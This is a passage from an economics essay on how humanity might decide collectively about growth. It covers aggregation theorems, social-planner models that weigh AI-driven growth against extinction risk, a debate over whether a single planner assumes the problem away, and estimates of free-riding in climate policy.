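This leads humanity to make plans it will not keep. Consider a proposal to give up 100 units of output in one year to gain 150 units 20 years later. At the time of the sacrifice, the patient bloc values the later gain at about 123, so it always favours the proposal. The impatient bloc values the gain at about 55, so it always opposes the proposal. If the sacrifice is due this year, the average value is about 89 and humanity refuses. If the sacrifice is due in 50 years, the patient bloc has about seven eighths of the weight in decisions about that year, so the weighted average is about 115 and humanity approves. Fifty years later, when the sacrifice is due at once, the average is about 89 again and humanity backs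 out, even though neither bloc has changed its mind.

Humanity can't, in general, avoid this by fixing a compromise rate and keeping to it for ever, as Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. They consider people who share a single stream of consumption and discount it at different constant rates. Any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and treats the same trade-off the same way whenever it arises must use one person's discount rate and give no weight to anyone whose rate is different. The table shows why, using one of their examples with numbers added. Each plan provides some consumption in each of three periods, and each row gives one person's valuation.

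| | Plan A: 10, 10, 10 | Plan B: 11, 4, 16 | Plan C: 12, 4, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counts only the first period** | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| **Halves the weight each period** | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| **Counts all periods equally** | 30 | 31 | 29 |

Suppose the group contains only the people in the top and bottom rows, and it adopts the middle row as a compromise. Both people prefer Plan B to Plan A, yet the compromise ranks Plan A higher. If all three people are members and vote, Plan B beats Plan A, Plan C beats Plan B, and Plan A beats Plan C, which is Condorcet's circle again.

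Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which subjects chose payments for other people, to whom the researchers had assigned different discount rates. About three quarters of the subjects were less patient about immediate choices than about distant ones, and fewer than 2 percent were fully consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the subjects made only one-off choices. To learn whether people abandon their plans, an experimenter would have to ask them again later.

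Millner and Heal have a more important objection to the theorem. A group can keep to its plans without a dictator if its members' weights change with the calendar date. In the example with two blocs, the patient bloc would start with half the weight and have seven eighths of it after 50 years and 98 percent after 100. They think this can be fair if the group's membership is fixed. Suppose twin sisters inherit equal shares of a fortune, and after ten years one has spent most of hers and the other has saved. Few people would want to divide the saver's money equally between them.

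They find the idea less realistic when different generations decide in turn, because each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh. Growth policy over a century would be decided in this way. The impatient voters of 2076 would have to accept an eighth of the total weight because of a plan made in 2026, before most of them were born.

People's discount rates differ enough for this to matter. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) uses survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate how each would value the future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon. The average of these individual values was $31, 5.6 times the value for a single person with average preferences. A few very patient people pull the average up, and the median was only $7. The dollar figures are rough, because the survey asked about private choices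 over short periods and Dong, Tol and Wang had to convert the answers into views about public policy. But the gap between the average value and the value for a person with average preferences remained large under all the other assumptions they tried.

### Agreeing to a race for opposite reasons

Decisions about growth also depend on what people expect to happen. In the standard theory, a rational person assigns each possible outcome a probability and a number for how good it would be, then chooses the option with the highest expected value. It seems natural for a group to do the same, using the averages of its members' probabilities and values.

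But this can conflict with what every member wants. Suppose two blocs are deciding whether to race to develop a powerful technology, and each thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning. Winning is worth +1 to a bloc and losing is worth −5, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser. If they don't race, both get 0. Each bloc expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 from racing, so both want to race. Yet whoever wins, one bloc gets +1 and the other gets −5, for an average of −2. An agent that averaged the blocs' values would therefore reject the race, whatever probability it gave each bloc of winning, even though both blocs want it.

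Even with unequal weights, the combined agent would approve the race only if it gave one bloc's values more than five sixths of the weight and also believed that this bloc was the likely winner.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose a group derives its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its values only from their values, adopts any probability on which they all agree, and never picks an option when everybody prefers another. Then its probabilities must be those of one member. Mongin (1995) proved a related theorem in which one member dictates either the group's probabilities or its values. Later work has tried to avoid these results by letting the group's beliefs be less precise than exact probabilities, but *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences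 under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to many preferences of this more flexible kind.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, says that most writers seem to prefer giving up the unanimity requirement to letting the group be irrational. He rejects the requirement too, but for the more direct reason that agreement can be "spurious", with people preferring the same option for conflicting reasons. In his main example, a poor country with old traditions can have a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect an influx of foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group will be disappointed. Mongin thinks that an outside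 body that would pay for the bridge shouldn't treat the unanimous vote as a reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons conflict.

This seems true of the race too. Only one bloc can gain the most, so the blocs' chances of doing so can't add up to more than 100 percent, and at least one bloc is overconfident. Such agreement can also affect how a group chooses its procedures. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes people who all support a two-thirds voting rule because each side is sure it has more than two thirds of the votes.

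Mongin shows that even unanimous beliefs can mislead. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will think it is probably the only one and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. They would have reached the right answer if they had told each other what they saw. Governments that hold separate evidence about a danger could make the same mistake, and averaging their conclusions would not correct it.

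### Ways round the theorems

Some of these theorems' assumptions don't hold in every real decision. For instance, sharing evidence could bring people's probabilities together, which would make their preferences easier to combine, as a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955 shows. He assumed that each member of a group maximises expected value, that the group does too, that they all use the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's values must then be a weighted sum of its members' values. If both blocs agreed that one of them had a 90 percent chance of winning the race, the other would expect −4.4 and refuse, so they would no longer vote unanimously for a race.

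Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, which can change the result considerably. In the survey of attitudes to carbon, Dong and colleagues got $31 a tonne with one vote per person, $34 with one vote per country, $43 with one vote per dollar of income, and $55 when they adjusted for a dollar being worth more to the poor. Even with fixed weights, a weighted sum gives a consistent ranking today and a different one later if the members discount at different rates.

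Where beliefs still differ, the group can keep a narrower unanimity rule that binds it only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that it can then average both beliefs and values. A group also has to learn from new evidence, and *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that it can do so rationally if it averages values but combines probabilities by multiplying them. Under either method, humanity could refuse the race, but somebody would then have to overrule two governments that both wanted it. An imagined planner could do that, but it would be much harder for a real institution that those governments had set up.

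A simpler way to avoid voting circles is for people's preferences to follow a common pattern. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in a line so that everyone has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of such voters never goes in a circle, and that the median voter's favourite wins. The growth example breaks this pattern only because Bloc 3 prefers both extremes to the middle. If it ranked slow growth second, slow growth would beat both other policies. Some evidence suggests that discussion brings people's preferences closer to this pattern.

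This cure works well for some questions about growth. A carbon tax can only be higher or lower, so if the people in the survey voted on it and each wanted a rate near their own estimate, they would settle on about $7 a tonne. A plan for growth is more complicated because it must also specify which countries and technologies should slow down, and when. Plans A, B and C in the earlier table differ only in how much they provide and when, yet that was enough to make the voters' collective preferences circular.

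Governments could also bargain instead of voting. They would need only a deal that each preferred to no deal, not a common ranking. If Bloc 2 cared about slow growth much more than the others cared about avoiding it, it could pay them to accept it. Payments show how strongly people feel, which rankings cannot do. If changing the deal required everyone's consent, a majority could not reopen it on its own. But growth continues if talks fail, so the blocs that want growth can hold out for a high price, and poor countries have little to pay with. Jackson and Yariv point out that a bargain may also need commitment devices, since the parties' joint view of what is best can change after they sign.

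States face all of these theorems and still act, which is the best reason not to be discouraged by them. French voters can have circular preferences about growth as easily as the world can, and they also differ in their discount rates and beliefs. The theorems rule out procedures that would work well for every possible combination of opinions, but a country can manage with one that usually works for the opinions its people hold. France does this by violating one or another of the theorems' conditions. Its government has a large say in what parliament votes on and in what order, its parties reduce the options to a few, and its constitution limits what later majorities can do. A world procedure would need similar shortcuts. Countries would have good reason to argue over them, because the same three blocs can end up with fast growth, slow growth or a halt depending on who arranges the votes.

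## What a single decision-maker would choose about growth

Economists who model growth usually avoid the problem of combining preferences by assuming a social planner with one discount rate, one set of beliefs and one scale for how good an outcome is. Whatever she chooses happens, and nobody else decides anything, so nobody can free-ride, break a promise or build a weapon out of fear of a neighbour. Economists know this is unrealistic, but it lets them find out which dilemmas about growth would remain if there were no conflict.

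In the models that follow, she weighs consumption against the danger of extinction. She adds up people's wellbeing over all future years, giving less weight to later years and multiplying each year's wellbeing by the probability that humanity is still alive. Her answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling no matter how rich people get. Any curvature above 1 implies such a ceiling, and most empirical estimates are above 1.

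### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), imagines that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A planner has to decide when to stop using it.

Another year of use gives the planner an extra 10 percent of a year's consumption but takes away 1 percent of the value of being alive. She should therefore stop once people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six, which rises as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, it reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold. By then the planner has knowingly accepted a 33 percent chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it reaches ten after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent, and she has accepted a risk of about 4 percent.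 If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, she would never start, because the stopping point would be five, which people have already passed.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, also considers a danger that comes only once, when AI arrives, and recalls the surprising finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. Suppose curvature is 2, the discount rate is 1 percent and the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes is 1 percent. For a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent, a person who cares only about her own life would accept a one-off extinction risk of about 5 percent. If AI also halved her yearly chance of dying, she would accept 29 percent, because extra years of life keep their value while extra consumption soon loses it. A planner who also gave weight to people not yet born would be more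 cautious.

A planner can also spend money to reduce the danger. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that a sum equal to one year's GDP would achieve half of this maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety in each of the ten years, even without counting future generations. The share averages more than 8 percent when Jones varies the assumptions. These high figures seem more reasonable when compared with the 2020 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

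Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that a planner would tolerate far less risk than Jones's planner would. In their main comparison, AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow at 30 percent a year forever, compared with 1.75 percent without AI. They ask what chance of extinction would leave the planner indifferent between adopting AI and going without it. The middle column of the table gives their answers for a discount rate of 3 percent.

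| Curvature | Risk the planner accepts, according to Growiec and Prettner | The same calculation if a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 45% | 67% |
| **1.5** | 0.28% | 21% |
| **2** | 0.001% | 11% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1 and conclude that the planner would accept almost no risk. But their numbers require people today to consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be just worth living. On that assumption, wellbeing is already so close to its ceiling that AI could add almost nothing to it. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life would be worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, while estimates from the United States are nearer five times. The right-hand column uses a ratio of four, which makes the tolerable risk much larger. Growiec and Prettner's claims that curvature matters and that the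 world spends too little on AI safety are better supported, since Jones reaches the second conclusion with a more ordinary value of life.

They also doubt that anything like a planner will make the decision. They think it will more probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk. They treat a curvature of 1 or less as a rough description of what such people would choose for everyone.

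### Why the planner might want faster growth

In Jones's models, the world is safe from extinction until people take the gamble. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) drops this assumption. Nuclear weapons already exist, so humanity runs some risk every year even if nobody invents anything else.

They begin with a model that has no planner, in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The probability of surviving to a given date is

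e^(−total hazard up to that date),

where the total hazard is the sum of the hazard rates in all the years so far. Humanity can last indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Suppose instead that technology stops advancing for good when the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity then has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain in the end, however small the yearly risk. Returning to a safer past would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world sent back to 1924 would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again, and if this happened often enough, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

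If the world is going to pass through every level of technology anyway, faster progress means less time at each. Passing through the dangerous levels twice as fast halves their total hazard. People living at the time would see the danger rise sooner and might well think the acceleration was a mistake, but their descendants would be more likely to exist.

This argument is useful only if advanced technology eventually makes the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with the philosopher David Thorstad that people have mostly asserted, rather than defended, the claim that we live in a temporary "time of perils". Their second model, which includes a planner, gives a reason to believe it.

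Let *A* be the most that the world could consume with its technology, and let *x* be the share of this that it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, perhaps by paying for the detection of new diseases or by banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is

constant × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where α and β are positive, β is greater than 1, and β is also greater than α. If *x* stays the same, better technology raises the hazard rate, and lowering *x* reduces it. Because β is greater than α, a society that kept its consumption constant and put all its growth into safety would become steadily safer. If β were smaller, only a fall in consumption towards nothing could save it.

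While the world is poor, the planner gives up nothing for safety. People badly need the consumption, and the future she would be protecting is worth less than it will be when people are rich. The hazard rate therefore rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, until she begins to give up some consumption for safety. With a curvature above 1, she eventually cuts the hazard rate fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting. With a curvature of 1 or less, she always values extra consumption too much to do this, so catastrophe is certain in the long run even though she has made no mistake by her own standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall of the hazard rate an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

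They illustrate the model with technology that improves by 2 percent a year, a discount rate of 2 percent, a curvature of 1.5 and a current hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate rises for about 25 years and then declines, and humanity's chance of surviving in the long run is about 65 percent. If technology leaped ahead by ten years overnight, humanity would skip ten years of hazard rates that add up to about 0.011, which would help survival exactly as much as a decade without any risk. This would multiply the chance of survival by e^0.011, raising it by about 0.7 percentage points.

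This example illustrates the direction of the effect and is not a forecast. The current hazard rate matches a figure Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate economics, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see. The effect does not require a planner who cares much about the distant future. At a discount rate of 2 percent, she gives a benefit 100 years away only about a seventh of the weight of the same benefit today.

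This planner still favors restraint. In the long run her technology improves by 2 percent a year, but she lets consumption grow by only 0.8 percent, so the share of potential output that people consume shrinks by 1.2 percent a year. After a century at that rate, it would be down to about 30 percent. She wants the world to invent things quickly but use them very carefully. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since one benefit of growth in the model is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

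### The danger of having a technology and the danger of developing it

The danger discussed so far comes from having a technology, as when two countries own nuclear missiles and might fire them in any year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Developing a technology may also be dangerous in itself, as when a laboratory runs an experiment whose outcome nobody can predict. They call this transition risk.

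Suppose that progress requires a series of experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster. Doing them over 20 years instead of 10 halves the yearly risk but doubles the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Stopping altogether is the safest policy, because the remaining experiments never take place. Under state risk, stopping eventually leads to disaster, because humanity remains exposed to the same danger year after year. Someone who wants to halt a technology and someone who wants to speed it up may therefore agree about how dangerous the future looks and disagree only about which kind of risk it holds.

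Speed does matter if the risk of an experiment depends on how many others are going on. If doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly risk, perhaps because people rush and have no time to learn from near misses, faster progress raises the total risk. A planner who has already begun to sacrifice consumption can offset some of this by taking more precautions when progress is fast. This works better with precautions that cover every laboratory in a city at once, such as testing wastewater for new pathogens, than with safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself.

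Most real technologies probably involve both kinds of risk. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk. They find that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth improves both prosperity and the chance of survival. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business blog 2PM, they explain that the rate may be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

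Even if the best growth rate is positive, it may be lower than the current one. Suppose that the yearly transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate, and that technology now grows at 2 percent a year. If state risk and transition risk are equally large today, 2 percent is also the safest rate for making any given amount of progress. If state risk is four times as large as transition risk, the safest rate is 4 percent, and if transition risk is four times as large, it is 1 percent. 2PM's claim to business leaders that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions" therefore goes beyond what the result supports, because the safest rate depends on how the two risks compare, and nobody has measured either.

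Delay can also be useful because it gives time for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, going slowly adds to state risk and doesn't change transition risk. But safety research produces knowledge that protects against every later model, and it can continue while development waits. Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, so a company that would have needed half of its computing power for development can start a year late, follow the same schedule with an eighth, and put the rest into safety.

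In Gan's scenario, developing at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Doing safety research first and developing later cuts this to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet its limits on risk and delay. Under this policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The scenario relies on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and the result might be very different if safety researchers needed the stronger models to study. Still, the scenario shows why a planner could want both fast growth in general and a pause in one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up everything together, and they accept that advancing vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more for safety.

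None of these models includes the rivals who make a pause difficult, except Gan's, where a rival appears only as a deadline that limits the delay to 12 months.

### Does the planner assume the problem away?

Aschenbrenner (2019) wrote the first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* alone. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that an early version treated the world's safety policy as one collective decision, and so assumed away nearly all of the problem. A single planner for the world would choose to set off no nuclear bombs in wars, and nobody would have built an arsenal. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, she would have prepared well enough to stop COVID-19 at the start. She would also be spending far more on clean energy research.

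Shulman gave two reasons why the real world differs. Even the largest country contains only a small fraction of the people whom a catastrophe would harm, and its politicians care more about their own terms of office than about the country, so everyone who could pay for safety receives too little of the benefit. Countries also take risks because they fear one another. Greater wealth makes the planner more careful because she is choosing between consumption and safety. A government that expects a rival to conquer it is choosing between two dangers, so it will build dangerous weapons however rich its citizens are.

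Trammell agreed that the world spends too little on safety and that division among countries is one cause, but he thought neglect of the future was a more important one. He estimated that the US government would be willing to pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared about foreigners as much as about Americans, and many orders of magnitude more if it cared only about what happened within its own borders but gave future generations the same weight as the present one. A planner with an ordinary discount rate already neglects the future, so on this view the model leaves out much of the problem, but far from all of it.

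Shulman replied that the order of importance was the reverse. Concern for the distant future can make rivalry worse, because it raises the value of controlling that future. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for attacking first, partly from fear of lasting totalitarian rule. People alive today also already have enough at stake to justify giving up a lot for safety. He thought that if present governments could bargain effectively, they would get almost all the benefit even if they didn't care about future generations.

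Trammell accepted the point about arms races but said it was separate from the problem of paying for a public good. Companies and regulators tolerate mistakes in biotechnology and AI because caution costs money, and he thought, though not firmly, that this carelessness was more likely to cause a catastrophe than an arms race between states. Shulman answered that the biological threats come from people who intend violence. With AI, he thought rational regulators of a global state would never accept a 1 percent chance of destroying society for slightly higher profits, and would instead delay the technology and spend enormous sums on testing it.

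Trammell and Shulman were partly answering different questions. Trammell asked what would most increase the amount a government is willing to pay, and he is surely right that counting all future generations would increase it more than counting all foreigners. Shulman asked what would be enough to make the world reasonably safe, and on that question the later evidence favours him. Jones's planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP on safety for purely selfish reasons. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention, without any special concern for the distant future. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a ten-thousandth of 1 percent of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out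 a lot, such as the cost of regulation, but including those omissions would probably not close so wide a gap.

The same evidence raises one problem for Shulman. If prevention is worth far more to people now alive than it costs, a country as large as the United States should be spending far more on it without waiting for an international agreement. Conflict between states cannot explain why it doesn't. Shulman recognised this in the exchange, noting that American coronavirus policy had failed to serve even the politicians who wanted to be re-elected. Assuming a single planner therefore leaves out some ordinary bad government, which would persist even under a world treaty.

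Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) concede part of the objection. Growth makes the world safer through policy only to the extent that governments balance consumption against safety, or eventually will. A general slowdown would reduce the total risk from existing technologies only if a policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh this benefit. In their example of such a failure, safety measures improve at a fixed pace over time, and nobody adjusts them when technology speeds up. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If it grows a little faster than in proportion to time, the danger outpaces the safety measures and the chance is zero.

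## How much restraint is lost when governments decide separately

Shulman objected that separate governments take far less care than a single planner would. A model with ten identical countries can quantify the difference.

Each country chooses an amount of restraint, *q*, at a cost to itself of *q*²/2. Each extra unit costs more than the one before: going from 0 to 1 costs 0.5, and going from 9 to 10 costs 9.5. This is a reasonable assumption, since a country would give up its least valuable polluting activities first. Every unit of restraint, wherever it happens, benefits each of the ten countries by 1. A country's payoff is therefore

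(total restraint by all ten countries) − *q*²/2.

A government that cares only about its own country gains 1 from each extra unit of restraint. At a level of *q*, it loses about *q* per unit by restraining a little more, so it stops at *q* = 1. The other countries' choices don't affect this decision, because they change the total but not what the government gains or loses from an extra unit of its own. All ten countries choose 1, the total is 10, and each ends with 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

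If the countries decide jointly, they count the benefit to all ten, so an extra unit of restraint is worth 10 and each country continues until *q* = 10. Total restraint is 100, and each country's net benefit is 100 − 50 = 50. Deciding separately loses 90 percent of the restraint and 81 percent of the net benefit. The loss of benefit is slightly smaller because the restraint that remains is the least burdensome.

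Now suppose one country abandons the joint plan and goes back to *q* = 1 while the other nine stay at 10. The total falls only to 91, so the defector ends with 91 − 0.5 = 90.5 and the others with 91 − 50 = 41. The defector gains 40.5, and the other nine lose 81 between them. Every country faces the same temptation, and if they all give in, they are back at 9.5. (Whether a smaller coalition could hold together is a question about treaties.)

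The loss grows with the number of countries. Each of *n* identical countries picks 1 unit of restraint when deciding alone and *n* units when deciding jointly, so 190 countries would lose 99.5 percent of the restraint. Differences in size reduce the loss. Suppose a country's benefit from each unit, and the amount it can cut at any given cost per unit, are both proportional to its size. If one of the ten countries made up 40 percent of the world and the other nine were equal in size, the large country would supply 16 units on its own and the others would supply 4 between them. The total would be 20 instead of 10, though the joint plan would still deliver 100.

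### Estimates from climate policy

Economists have made the same comparison for carbon emissions since the 1990s. *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) divides the world into ten regions in a model called RICE. Five of the regions, including the United States and China, act as single decision-makers. The other five are India and four groups of between two and 137 countries. Within a group, each government counts only its own share of the group's benefit from cutting emissions. In a region of 38 medium-sized countries such as Hungary and Bulgaria, each government counts one thirty-eighth. The table gives the results in 1990 dollars.

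| | Governments decide separately | Governments decide jointly |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut in world carbon dioxide emissions in 2000** | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| **Average carbon tax in 2000, per ton of carbon** | $0.24 | $6.19 |
| **Warming avoided by 2100** | 0.09°C | 0.22°C |
| **Net benefit over the whole period** | $43 billion | $344 billion |

Governments deciding separately would get about an eighth of the available benefit. Most of the voluntary effort would come from the United States and Europe, which are large enough to gain something from cutting emissions alone, while the smallest countries would choose a tax of about one cent. Nordhaus and Yang expected voluntary effort to decline slightly as other economies caught up, because countries of more equal size have less reason to act alone.

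Even the governments' joint policy is weak. It avoids only 0.22°C of an expected 3.06°C of warming, partly because they discount future wellbeing at 3 percent a year. At 1 percent, the joint tax would be about four times as high. So how much restraint is lost when governments decide separately depends on what they would have chosen together.

RICE also differs from the ten-country model in that not everyone gains from cooperation. Unless others compensated it, the United States would be slightly worse off under the joint policy than if all governments acted separately, because it would have to make large cuts early. The region of poorer countries would get nearly two thirds of the total benefit. But up to 2050, every region except Japan, including this one, would have less to consume under the joint policy than under no policy.

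*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) puts the gap much higher. It models trade between 13 large countries, the European Union and five other regions. A government acting alone sets a carbon tax equal to the harm that a ton of carbon dioxide does to its own residents, while a global planner sets one equal to the harm to everyone, estimated at $156 per ton. The paper's figures imply that free-riding prevents a cut of nearly 40 percent in global emissions. Nordhaus and Yang's joint tax works out at less than $2 per ton of carbon dioxide, so much of the change since 1996 comes from a higher estimate of the harm.

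### When restraint moves the problem elsewhere

Restraint in one country can also cause extra pollution in another, which economists call leakage. If Germany taxes carbon, a German steelmaker may lose orders to a competitor in a country that doesn't. Leakage can happen even if no production moves. When Germany burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices for these fuels fall and other countries burn more.

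Suppose that a quarter of each unit of restraint in the ten-country model is lost to leakage. An extra unit is then worth only 0.75 to the country that provides it, so each government chooses 0.75 units. After leakage, their total is about 5.6 units instead of 10. A joint plan that limits every country's emissions prevents leakage, so it still achieves 100.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculated that taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them would close only 3.4 percent of the gap caused by free-riding, even if every country designed these border taxes as well as possible. Governments tax each foreign industry on its average emissions, so a single firm gains almost nothing by becoming cleaner. Many emissions also come from goods and services that never cross a border. And border taxes lower energy prices abroad, which causes more leakage.

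*The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement* (Larch and Wanner, 2022) estimates that an American withdrawal would eliminate more than a third of the emissions cuts promised under the agreement. Most of this loss would come from the United States no longer making its own cuts, and the rest from leakage as fossil fuels became cheaper.

One country's policies can also help reduce emissions in others. German subsidies for solar power in the 2000s helped make solar panels cheap everywhere, including in countries that had made no promise to cut emissions. A country's own emissions figures may therefore understate the effect of developing a substitute, and may overstate the effect of simply closing factories.

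### Could a large country gain by acting alone?

The estimates so far suggest that no country would cut its emissions deeply out of self-interest. *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) disputes this for the largest economies. It calculates a "domestic cost of carbon", the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does within the country or region that emits it. A self-interested government should keep cutting emissions as long as avoiding another ton costs less than this damage.

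| | Domestic cost per ton | Share of the economy worth decarbonizing alone |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, conventional damages** | $22 | 30% |
| **United States, Bilal and Känzig's damages** | $226 | 86% |
| **European Union, conventional damages** | $28 | 32% |
| **European Union, Bilal and Känzig's damages** | $216 | 84% |

In every row, the first 23 percent would pay for itself even if climate change did no harm, because some clean technologies are already cheaper. The European figures are less certain than the American ones because Bilal and Känzig had to assume that cutting emissions costs the same in Europe as in the United States.

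Bilal and Känzig's result depends on how they measure damage. Most earlier studies compared a country's output in unusually hot years with its output in other years, and found that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers GDP by 1 to 3 percent. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024, revised January 2026) instead uses natural fluctuations in global temperature, and finds a loss of more than 20 percent. Bilal and Känzig argue that droughts, storms and extreme rain depend more on the global climate, especially the oceans, than on local temperature. The earlier studies also compared countries within the same year, which cancels out anything that harms all of them at once.

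These figures still leave a gap between national and global interests. A ton of carbon dioxide does more than $1,200 of damage worldwide, over five times the damage it does to the United States. But a country that has already cut 86 percent of its emissions has little left to cut. The ten-country model would give the same result if each unit of restraint were worth 10 to every country instead of 1, and no country could restrain itself by more than 10 units. Every government would then choose the maximum without any agreement.

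Small countries have much less reason to act. If damage is proportional to GDP, a country with an economy one twentieth the size of the United States' would have a domestic cost of only about $11 a ton. The European result assumes that the EU's member governments act as a single agent.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), however, argue in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* that historical data cannot reliably reveal how climate affects output, because the effect varies too much between places and periods. They accept that emissions do harm and object only to confident estimates of how much. In a thread about the paper, Curtin says that one of Bilal and Känzig's two datasets gives results that are sensitive to El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather around the world. A year of El Niño may harm economies in ways that the same amount of steady warming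 would not. The other dataset gives more robust results but omits many of the countries most exposed to the climate. Bilal and Känzig report similar estimates when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

Owen and Schneider (2026), in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, place Bilal and Känzig's estimate at the upper end of the published range and treat it as one possibility among several. They also note that *Nature* retracted another prominent high estimate after critics found, among other problems, that an error in the data for Uzbekistan had affected the global result. Bilal and Känzig used a different method, so the retraction isn't direct evidence against their estimate, but it is a reason to wait for others to confirm such a large number.

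*Quantifying climate damages when regions trade* (Astier, Barrows and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure in between. When heat damages one country's output, its trading partners suffer too, so comparisons between countries understate the harm. Allowing for this, the paper estimates that each degree of global warming lowers world output by 4.6 percent. In its simulations, a method like Bilal and Känzig's could overestimate or underestimate the damage.

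If American damage shrank in proportion, the domestic cost of carbon would be about $50 a ton, and the United States, acting alone, would gain by decarbonizing somewhat under 40 percent of its economy. This rough scaling suggests that the largest economies have more reason to act by themselves than they do in RICE, but that most of the restraint would still depend on cooperation. If Bilal and Känzig are right after all, free-riding cannot explain why the United States has not cut its emissions much further. Its government would be neglecting its citizens' interests, as it seems to do with spending on catastrophic risks.

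### Dangers with a threshold

In the ten-country model, every unit of restraint does the same amount of good. Some dangers may have a threshold. If a certain amount of warming would destroy an ice sheet, restraint that falls just short of preventing that warming will not save it. People might cooperate better when falling short means disaster.

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they faced a known risk of losing it all. If every player put in €2 each round, the group would reach the target exactly and each player would keep €20.

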